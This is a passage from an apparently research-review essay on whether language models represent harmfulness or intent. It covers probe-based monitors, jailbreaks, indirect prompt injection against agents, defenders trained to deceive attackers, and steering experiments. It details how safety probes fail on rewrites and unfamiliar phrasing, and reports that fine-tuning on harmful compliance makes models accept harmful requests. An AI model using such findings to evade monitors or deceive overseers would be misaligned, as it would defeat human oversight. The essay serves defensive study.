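| Qwen3-14B, trained for both tasks | 58.7% | 42.4% |

The estimates are less accurate than they may look. The attacker started with no information in about 34% of the test scenarios, so a defender that always wrote "the attacker knows nothing" would be right that often. The untrained Qwen model barely beat this. When the attacker pretended to know things it didn't, accuracy fell to 24.7% for Gemini and 22.0% for GPT-5.4, which is worse than always giving the same answer. These defenders relied too much on evidence that the attacker could fake, which is the same weakness a false flag exploits.

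Estimating what an attacker knows and fooling that attacker seem to be connected. Training Qwen only to fool attackers raised the accuracy of its estimates from 36.0% to 49.0%, and training it only to make good estimates raised its success at fooling informed attackers from 13.2% to 40.6%. But the trained defenders also had longer conversations and learned to ask the attacker what it already knew, so they may have become better at getting attackers to reveal information rather than at inferring knowledge from the same evidence.

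The researchers also told the untrained Qwen defender what the attacker really knew. Its success against informed attackers rose from 16.7% to 59.4%, so the defender could use this information when given it. This doesn't show that its own estimates guided its replies in the ordinary runs. A model can also learn to estimate what attackers know without getting better at fooling them. After extra training on estimates alone, the model's estimates were right 50.7% of the time, but it fooled only 26.0% of all attackers, compared with 36.0% before any training. It had learned to keep asking questions and often never lied.

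The scoring therefore measures how well a defender identifies an attacker's *knowledge*, but not the attacker's goal or motive, because Xiao and colleagues assume that everyone who talks to the defender is hostile. They treat distinguishing attackers from ordinary users as a separate problem. Minimal pairs could turn the study into a test of intention. Half of the people asking about Diana could be colleagues who need to send her a contract, with the same prior knowledge and opening question as the attackers. The defender would then have to use the rest of the conversation to decide whom to help.

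### Can behaviour show that a model represents anything?

Some people would object that no amount of correct behaviour can establish what happens inside a model. In the mirror test, an animal seems to recognise itself if it sees a red dot on its forehead in a mirror and touches its own head. Hu and colleagues point out that an engineer could build a robot that passes by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, without recognising itself. They similarly distinguish between a model that gives the same answers as people and one that reaches them by the same kind of computation.

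*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises Kosinski's argument that if models pass the accepted tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman replies that a test can be valid for people and still be unreliable for machines, because we can take into account how each is likely to produce its answers. This seems right, because a model may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of the false-belief task, while few children have read that many.

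A finite set of answers never identifies a single mechanism, as the objection says, but a good test can rule out particular mechanisms, and each control described above targets one. The robot would fail as soon as someone put the red dot on the wall. A table of memorised answers would also have trouble with a large enough test. With 20 commands, 50 servers, 50 tickets and 10 wordings, an experimenter can generate 500,000 items and choose from them at random after training. A model that gets these right must be using something that generalises.

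Behaviour can even establish one of the three requirements for a representation, that information about the goal is present in the hidden states. If the model answers in one word, it computes that answer *Y* from a hidden state *R*, so the answer can't contain more information about the goal *Z* than the hidden state does:

*I*(*Y*, *Z*) ≤ *I*(*R*, *Z*).

If two goals are equally common in the test and the model names the right one 90% of the time, the hidden state must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the goal, out of a possible one. That information could still be about something that merely coincides with the goal in the test items, so the items have to vary the goal independently of names and authorisation.

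Behaviour is weaker evidence about how the model organises this information. One model might work out the technician's goal once and use it to label the session, forecast the next step and answer the counterfactual question. Another might have learned a separate rule for each task. Researchers could tell them apart by their errors, because if the first model mistakes the goal, it should make matching errors on all three tasks. If both models answer everything correctly, researchers would have to examine and change their hidden states.

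## Reading malice from hidden states

A probe can test whether a model's hidden states contain information that its answers don't reveal. Probes can also serve as alarms that need little extra computation, because the model computes its hidden states anyway. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) note in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic already runs probes of this kind in many of its products. Researchers trained the published probes on labels such as whether a request is harmful or whether an agent has just read an attacker's text, not on labels for malice or intent, which the probes are often said to detect.

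### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe calculates

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot means the probe multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the products. The function σ turns the result into a probability. The weights can also be seen as a direction, and the probe measures how far the hidden state lies along it.

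Suppose the probe has to tell thefts (*y* = 1) from audits (*y* = 0). Its error on one log entry is −log *p* if the entry is a theft and −log(1 − *p*) if it is an audit, so a confident wrong answer costs a lot. After each entry, training reduces the error by changing the weights slightly:

*w* ← *w* − *η*(*p* − *y*)*h*, and *b* ← *b* − *η*(*p* − *y*),

where *η* is the step size. Take an invented hidden state with only two numbers, *h* = (2, −1), and a probe with *w* = (0.5, 0.2) and *b* = −0.3. Then *w*·*h* + *b* is 0.5, and the probe gives a 62% chance of theft. If the entry is really an audit and *η* is 0.1, the weights become about (0.38, 0.26) and the constant about −0.36. The same entry now gets 53%. Training repeats this over thousands of entries until the errors stop shrinking or a set number of rounds is over.

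The researchers then test the probe on entries that it hasn't seen. They can count how often it is right at a fixed threshold, usually *p* = 0.5, or they can calculate its AUC (also called AUROC), the ranking measure that Campbell and colleagues used for refusals. For one randomly chosen item of each kind,

AUC = *P*(malicious score > benign score) + ½ *P*(equal scores).

A probe's accuracy and AUC can differ sharply. If the probe scores every malicious item 0.4 and every benign item 0.1, its AUC is a perfect 1, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it classifies every malicious item as benign.

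### What a good score shows

If the probe does well on new entries, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the label. But the researchers added the probe, and the model's later layers may not use the direction it found. Only a causal test, such as steering along a harmfulness direction, can show whether they do.

The probe may also have memorised its examples. *Control tasks*, which *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) traces to Hewitt and Liang, help to detect this. In the audit example, an experimenter could randomly assign each account name a colour, red or blue, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the colours are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising which account has which. If it predicts colours in new logs from the same accounts as well as it predicts theft, its score on theft may also come from memorised accounts.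 If it predicts theft much better than colour, that explanation is less likely.

A control task doesn't protect against confounded data. A probe that only detects the ticket numbers on audits hasn't memorised anything, so it will pass the control task easily. Catching it requires test data that includes audits without ticket numbers and thefts with them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that separate malicious from benign requests. Requests were labelled by their harmfulness. Each probe read the hidden state of the last token, usually at the last layer, and was trained on one collection of malicious requests and one of ordinary ones. The table gives the range of accuracy across models and datasets. The first four rows cover seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and the two rows on rewrites cover three of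 those models.

| Test items | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the training collections | Both kinds | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly, an unseen benign collection | Benign | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench, an unseen malicious collection | Malicious | 0.0–30.5% |
| AdvBench, an unseen malicious collection | Malicious | 0.4–43.4% |
| Harmless rewrites of malicious requests | Benign | 8.0–37.0% |
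| The same rewrites, paraphrased | Benign | 82.7–100% |

The near-perfect scores on familiar collections were easy to get. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words or short runs of words, and its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A probe that read the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, was right 94% to 98% of the time. These results show that a high score on this test requires no understanding of harm, though they don't prove that the last-layer probe relied on word counts.

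Most probes classified most requests in the unseen malicious collections as benign. The Gemma 3 27B probe trained on the ForbiddenQuestions collection detected none of the HarmBench requests. It also classified about 90% of the Dolly requests as benign, so it apparently treated almost any unfamiliar request as harmless.

GPT-4o made the harmless rewrites by replacing the dangerous content of each request while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified between 63% and 92% of these rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, accuracy largely recovered. The probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest questions, such as the one about killing a Python process, as malicious. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned typical phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

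The false alarms on the rewrites are good evidence for this conclusion. The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence, because a probe that labels any unfamiliar input benign would also classify the paraphrases correctly. Paraphrasing the malicious originals in the same way would have tested for this, but the study reports no such test.

### A probe can fail when the model succeeds

These failures could occur even if the models themselves represent harm as well as phrasing, as a simple example shows. Suppose a hidden state contains two independent pieces of information, *M* and *F*. *M* is +1 for a malicious request and −1 for a harmless one. *F* is +1 if the phrasing is typical of the malicious training collection and −1 if it isn't. The two affect the hidden state along separate directions, with strengths *r* and *s*.

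In the training data, every malicious request has the typical phrasing and no benign request does, so *M* and *F* are always equal. Either would be enough to predict the label. Standard training keeps the weights small, which leads the probe to use both pieces of information in proportion to their strength. Its score for a request is then proportional to

*r*²*M* + *s*²*F*.

If phrasing is twice as strong as malice, with *r* = 1 and *s* = 2, a harmless rewrite with the typical phrasing scores −1 + 4 = 3, and the probe classifies it as malicious. A malicious request with different phrasing scores 1 − 4 = −3, and the probe classifies it as benign. Wang and colleagues found both kinds of error. The hidden states in this example still contain perfect information about malice, and a probe trained on data in which *M* and *F* vary separately would find it.

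Wang and colleagues also plotted the hidden states along the directions in which they varied most, and the harmless rewrites lay close to the malicious originals. They take this to mean that the hidden states reflect structure more than meaning. In the invented example, however, such a plot would mainly show phrasing, and the weaker direction for malice could be hard to see.

Another of their results suggests the models do have the relevant information. When asked directly whether a request was harmful, three models were right about 96.5% to 100% of the time on each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Some of the hidden states behind those answers must have contained information that correlated with harmfulness. But the researchers didn't ask the models about the harmless rewrites, so the models may have relied on alarming phrasing too. Asking the question could also have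 led the models to compute something they otherwise wouldn't have.

### Probes that held up

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got much better results on unfamiliar data. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025), the team trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect what they call harmful user intent. They labelled a prompt as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the benign ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests.

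They also made the data harder. They wrapped some harmful requests in *jailbreaks*, texts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. In other prompts, they kept the dangerous text but added an instruction that made the task innocent, such as counting the text's words. The linear probe still scored almost perfectly when tested on jailbreaks and innocent instructions absent from its training data, and on other collections, including AdvBench.

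Differences in training data probably explain most of the gap between the DeepMind results and those of Wang and colleagues. In the DeepMind data, the same dangerous words could appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, so a probe couldn't rely on them to predict the label. Smith and colleagues also noticed that the harmful prompts were all instructions while the benign ones included questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before training. Wang and colleagues may have had the opposite problem. If the malicious requests in ForbiddenQuestions were mostly questions, as the name suggests, a probe could have learned to associate questions with malice and then missed the harmful requests in HarmBench, which are instructions. The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, since Wang and colleagues' probes also did badly at the middle layer. But nobody has compared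 the two training recipes on the same model and test, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

The DeepMind label depends on what the user wants the model to do with dangerous words, so it is closer to a goal than a label for the words alone would be. It still doesn't cover the user's motive, because a hired tester and a criminal who send the same jailbreak get the same label.

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) also write about "adversarial intent", but their labels mark whether a prompt is harmful. At each layer, they find the direction that best separates harmful from safe prompts, then measure how far a new prompt lies along it. For harmful prompts, this value stays near zero in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then rises steadily. They interpret the rise as the model gradually inferring intent. However, they fit a new direction at each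 layer, so the rise may only mean that harmful and safe prompts are easier to tell apart in later layers, whatever distinguishes them.

### Sparse autoencoders

The main purpose of the DeepMind study was to test *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a hidden state *h* into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero:

*z* = *f*(*W*·*h* + *c*),

where *W* and *c* are learned and *f* sets most of the values to zero. A second step rebuilds *h* from *z*. Training rewards the network for rebuilding *h* accurately while using few non-zero numbers. Each position in *z* is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept a person would recognise. In the DeepMind study, one of them responded to question marks, which is how the team discovered the difference between its two collections.

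A probe using only the best of these features did worse than the ordinary probe. Probes with five or more were almost perfect on familiar data but did worse on the new collections. Smith and colleagues had expected a probe with only a few features to do better on unfamiliar data, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental differences. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, similarly found that these features gave no consistent advantage over simple methods on difficult probing tasks.

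Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied to the DeepMind team that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce probes that work better on new data. A member of the team answered that such a large gap suggests the autoencoders had not found the right concept, either because they were poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model. An ordinary probe could still work in the second case, because it can combine many loosely related signs, such as danger, violence and profanity. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model has one representation of what the user is trying to do.

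### Leaving out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect of unfamiliar data on a larger scale, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Each prompt was labelled "malicious" or "benign", and the malicious ones included harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents and attempts to extract secret information.

The usual method pools all the datasets, trains a probe on four-fifths of the prompts and tests it on the rest. Fomin also trained each probe on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out.

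| Model | AUC, datasets mixed | AUC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The lower figures are still far above chance, so the probes had learned something that applied to data they weren't trained on, but the results were uneven. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents, out of the training data, the probe for Llama detected 98.9% of those attacks, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model detected none.

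The obvious explanation for the gap is that the probes had learned to recognise datasets. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so knowing where a prompt came from was often enough to label it. A separate classifier could name the source from the Llama model's sparse autoencoder features 96.6% of the time. To find the features that depended on a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight *w* in the full probe with its weight after leaving out dataset *i*, and took the lowest ratio:

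*r* = min over *i* of *w*(without *i*) / *w*(full).

A value near 1 means that the feature stays useful whichever dataset is left out, and a low or negative value suggests a shortcut. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts by this measure. But when Fomin removed them, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points out of 100 because other features took their place, so he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

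Removing the directions that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy by 1.75 points on average, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about malice, which makes it hard to remove one without the other. Part of the gap may also have less worrying explanations. A left-out dataset may contain a type of attack that the others don't. The overall AUC also compares scores from many separately trained probes, and some probes may tend to give higher scores than others.

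None of these labels records what the writer of a prompt wanted. For example, all 9,998 attack prompts in one dataset come from a public prompt-injection challenge. The contestants presumably had permission to attack the system, as CTF players do, and so were not acting maliciously.

### Asking the model to classify first

A probe might detect harmful requests better if the model is first asked directly whether the request is harmful, because the question may lead the model to work out the answer. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) tested this idea. Both authors work for Zenity, a security company, so they have a commercial interest in probes that work. They added a short instruction after the user's message and read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. The table shows how many points the instruction added to the AUC, averaged over nine datasets, each held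 out of training in turn.

| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify it by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign improved the probe's ranking by up to almost 4 points. But asking it to choose between the unexplained labels A and B helped about as much. On Llama and Gemma, the two sets of labels were equivalent to within 2 points. The gain in ranking therefore doesn't seem to come from asking the model about malice. Naming the real classes did seem to help the probe catch more attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, though David and Fomin describe that measurement as noisy.

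The wording of the instruction may partly explain why the labels mattered so little. It required the model to start its answer with "Input is", followed by the class. The probe read the hidden state just before "Input", when the model didn't yet need to have reached a verdict. Reading the hidden state just before the class name might give a different result. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe reads true harmfulness.

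### Attacks hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker can also hide instructions in an email or web page for someone's AI agent to read, which is called an *indirect prompt injection*. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect it in eight models, including the very large GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The agents worked in AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications such as a bank and an office. An agent counted as exposed to an attack if the last tool result it had read contained injected text, whether or not it obeyed that text. The label didn't cover what the attacker ultimately wanted.

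The best probes had an AUC of 0.934 to 0.979 on applications, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from training. They also detected attacks that another model had rewritten until they succeeded, so the agent's hidden states contained information about the attack even though it followed the attacker's instructions. When Dong and colleagues used the probe as an alarm that added a short warning to the agent's reasoning, the success rate of attacks on Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 34.6% to zero. That makes the probe useful, but the warning gave the agent the information in words, so the result doesn't show that the agent could have used the information in its hidden states.

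The probes also may not have detected the attacks themselves. Kale and Vishwanath repeated this kind of training on six models and compared the probes with a simple classifier that had no access to the models or the text. It used only seven numbers, such as the position in the conversation and the length of the tool results. Even in new applications, this classifier had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.96. AgentDojo inserts attacks at predictable moments, and an attack usually makes a tool result longer. Testing on new applications doesn't remove these clues if the new applications share them.

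Kale and Vishwanath then built matched cases like those in a good behavioural test. They also trained new probes, using some of these cases as harmless examples. The figures are medians over the six models, for applications the probes had seen in training.

| What the agent has just read | Attack? | Flagged by standard probe | Flagged after matched training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tool result without the injection | No | 80% | 17% |
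| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | No | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a person | No | 90% | 33% |
| The attacker's request in plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% |

The standard probe raised an alarm 98% of the time whether the agent had read a plain-text attack or a harmless notice that looked like one, so an alarm was no evidence of which it had read. After matched training, an alarm was almost nine times as likely for the attack as for the harmless notice. The model and the type of probe were the same apart from small changes in the fitting method, and Kale and Vishwanath showed that the training data accounted for most of the improvement. This supports the argument that a probe's failure may reflect its training data more than the model. The probes with matched training were less reliable in new applications, where they flagged only 58% of the plain-text attacks at the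 same threshold.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in an agent that reads screenshots. Their probe had an AUC of 0.998 at distinguishing screens with a malicious banner from ordinary screens. But when they replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length, the probe couldn't reliably tell the malicious banner from the meaningless one. The test used only 20 attacks and one model, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

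### Safe and unsafe uses of the same action

An agent can also do harm without any suspicious text. If a user asks it to review an invoice and it pays the invoice, the payment may look normal. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, studied such cases using pairs of records with identical messages and final actions. The records in each pair differed only in the description of the tool the agent used, because one version left out some information. The label was whether the agent's use of the tool was unsafe, not whether anyone intended harm.

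Three *guard models*, which developers train to label content as safe or unsafe, did no better than chance on these pairs. But a direction in the guards' hidden states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and in general-purpose models this rose to as much as 98%. When the researchers made the same change to the description of a tool that the agent hadn't used, ranking accuracy fell to about chance. So the hidden states must have contained information about how the tool related to the action, not just about missing text.

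Jiao and Anderson also found the direction that separated openly harmful content from safe content. It was nearly at right angles to the direction for unsafe tool use, and each direction ranked the other kind of pair less accurately. A probe for harmful content may therefore miss an agent that exceeds its instructions. Their combined detector, which used hidden states from several layers, averaged 86.2 out of 100 on six benchmarks when trained on examples from all of them. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, the average fell to 65.7, only 4.6 points above the best guard model.

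Researchers could use similar pairs to look for intention. The example with two tickets and two servers would suit a linear probe, because the probe can't solve it by adding up separate evidence from the ticket and the server. If the probe succeeds on new servers, the hidden states must combine the two facts. The same probe should fail on a copy of the model with random weights, since a large network can combine its inputs in useful ways by accident. The test would also need the cases in which authorisation and intention differ, with labels for what the technician was trying to do. The datasets used for the probes described here don't have these labels.

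## Causal tests of what the model uses

A causal test changes a model's hidden state but not its input text. If the model's answer then changes in the way predicted from the information a probe found, and other changes of the same size don't have this effect, the model probably uses that information.

### Two ways to change a hidden state

Steering replaces the hidden state *h* with *h* + *αv*. In the earlier example of thefts and audits, the simplest choice of *v* is the *difference of means*, *μ*(theft) − *μ*(audit), where each *μ* is an average hidden state at one layer and one token position.

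Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for thefts and (1, 2) for audits. Then *v* would be (2, −1), and setting *α* = 1 would move an audit log's hidden state from (1.5, 1.5) to (3.5, 0.5). A negative *α* would move a theft log's hidden state towards the audits. Because *v* includes every average difference between the two groups, it would also reflect length if the theft logs were longer.

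Researchers can also swap hidden states between two inputs, a method known as activation patching or interchange intervention. They run the model on one log (the donor) and save its hidden state at a chosen layer and position. They then run the model on a second log (the recipient), put the donor's hidden state in the same place, and let the later layers continue from there. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that they can swap anything from a whole layer to a single neuron. To swap only part of a hidden state, they use

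*h*′ = *h*(recipient) + *P*(*h*(donor) − *h*(recipient)),

where *P* keeps the part of the difference that lies along chosen directions and discards the rest.

A swap's score is the fraction of the gap between the model's answers for the two logs that the swap closes. If the model gives a 10% chance of theft for the audit log, 90% for the theft log and 70% for the audit log after the swap, the score is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a component with a score near 1 as sufficient to carry the information, and the method as a basis for definitive causal claims. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a more cautious view from Heimersheim and Nanda, that a swap is evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up and not a full explanation. The cautious view is right, because the last token's hidden state at the last layer determines the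 model's next word, so swapping it gives a perfect score for that word whatever the question was about.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Language models usually refuse harmful requests, so it is hard to tell from refusals alone whether they represent harmfulness at all. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used steering to separate representations of harmfulness from refusal in three small open models: Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

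A chat template adds a few markers after the user's request to show that the model's turn has begun. When the researchers left these markers out, the refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms partly at the markers, so the researchers compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. The model has read the whole request by either token, so both hidden states could hold information about all of it.

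At each position and layer, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other requests by

*s* = cos(*h*, *μ*(refused harmful)) − cos(*h*, *μ*(accepted harmless)),

where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. The most informative requests are the model's mistakes, because there harmfulness and refusal disagree.

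| Request | Closer group at the last token of the request | Closer group at the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

On average, the hidden states at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama 2 the second pattern appeared only in later layers. Differences in wording could explain part of this grouping. The researchers had to add requests from another collection, Sorry-Bench, to find enough harmful ones that the models accepted with the full template, and Sorry-Bench may phrase its requests differently.

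The steering results are stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction, the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and a refusal direction, the difference between refused and accepted requests at the end of the template. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. But both cause refusals, so refusal rates can't show that the directions represent different things.

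The researchers therefore designed a task in which a harmful request should get a "yes". After each request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as one about killing the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also a word models typically use to refuse.

| Request | Steering | Usual answer |
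|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Stays "No" |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Stays "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly" and the refusal direction kept it at "No", although both had caused refusals before. If the harmfulness direction simply pushed the model to refuse, it should have favoured "No" as well.

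The comparison is less clean than it looks in the table, because the researchers applied the two directions in different places. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the question and the template too, where it could directly affect the choice of word. When they restricted the refusal direction to the request, it had almost no effect, whereas the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement. That still separates the two directions, but it is a weaker result than two opposite effects. The researchers also had to word the question differently for different models, because the models sometimes answered the original request instead.

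These models also seem to represent more than one kind of harmfulness. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, steering Qwen2 away from that category's own harmfulness direction produced "No" in up to 100% of cases. The direction for political campaigning did so in only 32% of cases, and the average over all categories in 52%.

Two further results support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. After the researchers trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models accepted new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores hardly changed. *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers, and reports the same structure in five model families.

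These experiments are good evidence that small chat models contain usable information about harmfulness, since changing that information changes the model's judgement. It is less clear how widely this holds, because a detector built on Qwen2's harmfulness score caught only 34% of the unsafe messages in ToxicChat, an unfamiliar dataset.

However, the added question is about the harm a request could cause, which is different from what an actor intends. The model also had no record of anyone's behaviour from which to infer a goal. The study came closest to varying purpose with a set of jailbreaks that use persuasion, one of which presents a plan for breaking into a government database as a purely educational exercise. Some of these jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness score below zero, so the score may respond to a stated purpose. But they also rewrite most of the request, so the change in wording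 could have had the same effect.

### What a character believes

Researchers have learned more about how models track what a character *believes*. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In Mistral 7B, the probes could detect what was true in the story from many heads. They could detect what the main character believed from only a minority of heads, and changing those representations substantially changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

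*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used swaps to work out the steps. In the stories, two people each fill an opaque container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Each test used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. Suppose the first person pours beer, the second pours coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". In the donor story, the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned.

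In Llama 3 70B, swapping the last token's hidden state after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the hidden state contained the answer itself. Swapping it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At these layers, the hidden state apparently means something like "the first drink mentioned", so the model retrieves "beer" from the recipient story. Prakash and colleagues had predicted this answer from their account of the mechanism, which makes it much better evidence for that account than a swap that merely copies the donor's answer.

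Other stories stated whether one person could see what the other did. The researchers replaced the hidden states of a sentence saying the person could not see with those of a sentence saying the person could. The model's answer then changed from "unknown" to the drink that the person would have seen. This worked in layers 10 to 23. The model was therefore using information about who saw what.

Steele, Wen and Han extend this work in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Their prompts state, for example, that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. The model has to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or about what is true. The researchers searched for a small set of directions in the model's activations at the end of the question that determine whether it reports the belief or the fact. They replaced the activations along these directions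 with those from a sentence about another object in another colour. The model then switched between the cup's own two colours in 100% of cases in three model families, whereas it would have named the other object's colour if the swap had copied that sentence's content.

The directions for "belief" had little effect when the researchers used them to switch to "reality", and vice versa. Removing the belief directions from an ordinary run of OLMo 2 7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In the one model where they tried other verbs, the directions found with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

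A probe isn't enough to show what the model uses. At the colour word, a probe could perfectly distinguish a colour someone believed from the true one. But when Steele and colleagues changed the directions there that control which colour the model names, answers about belief and about reality changed almost equally, so those directions didn't distinguish belief from reality. The model selected between the two later, at the end of the question.

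These stories either state the belief or make it easy to work out from what someone saw. A defender has to infer an intention from actions that often have several explanations, and nobody has shown that models infer intentions by a similar mechanism.

### Goals, but mostly the model's own

*CoSToM* (2026) comes closer to testing for intention. It takes the hidden states that a model computes while reading a dialogue, inserts them into a second copy of the model, and asks that copy about a speaker's beliefs, desires or intentions. The second copy may be able to describe an intention that the first represented, but it might also infer the intention itself from other information in the hidden states. Much like a probe, this method tests whether the information is present rather than whether the model uses it.

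The most detailed causal study of goals, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026), examines the model's own goals. Its definition, based on Bratman, requires a goal to form before the action, allow different means in different circumstances, and last until the action is finished. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 Coder 32B lists of two to four programming tasks and looked for a representation of the task the model was about to start.

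The researchers found a representation of the model's upcoming task in the outputs of 122 attention heads. Given these outputs from three tokens before the model began a task, another run of the model could describe the task. A model judge that accepted partial matches marked over 90% of the descriptions correct. When the researchers moved the outputs from a Python program to a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same task in C++, with different code, so the outputs probably represent more than particular words.

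The model seems to keep rereading the task list and comparing it with what it has written so far. The researchers also found that it doesn't carry its goal forward from one token to the next. When they changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to a different task about 94% of the time. Transferring information about which tasks were already finished produced the predicted task in 57% of cases, compared with about 3% when they made the same change to randomly chosen heads.

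This model is acting on a list, like the shopper in Anscombe's example. A security analyst needs a model to infer someone else's list from their behaviour, like the detective. The model might use the same heads for both tasks, but the study doesn't test this.

### Swapping an intention

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have swapped a model's representation of an actor's intention while keeping the security event the same. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) comes close. It compared Qwen3 8B's hidden states for harmful requests with and without personal memories about the user. Adding the memories moved the hidden states towards the harmless end of what the study calls a harmful-intent direction. However, that direction was calculated from the difference between two collections of requests, so it may partly reflect their phrasing. The analysis also didn't include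 a swap to test whether the movement affected the model's answers.

The missing experiment could compare two logs of the technician with a ticket to audit server A. In both, she runs `net localgroup administrators` on A. In one, she has just opened the audit checklist, while in the other she has just looked up who gets an alert when somebody copies files from A. The command, the server and her authorisation are the same, but her probable intention differs. The experimenter would need many such pairs, with the clues varied as in a good behavioural test, and would first check that the model answers them correctly.

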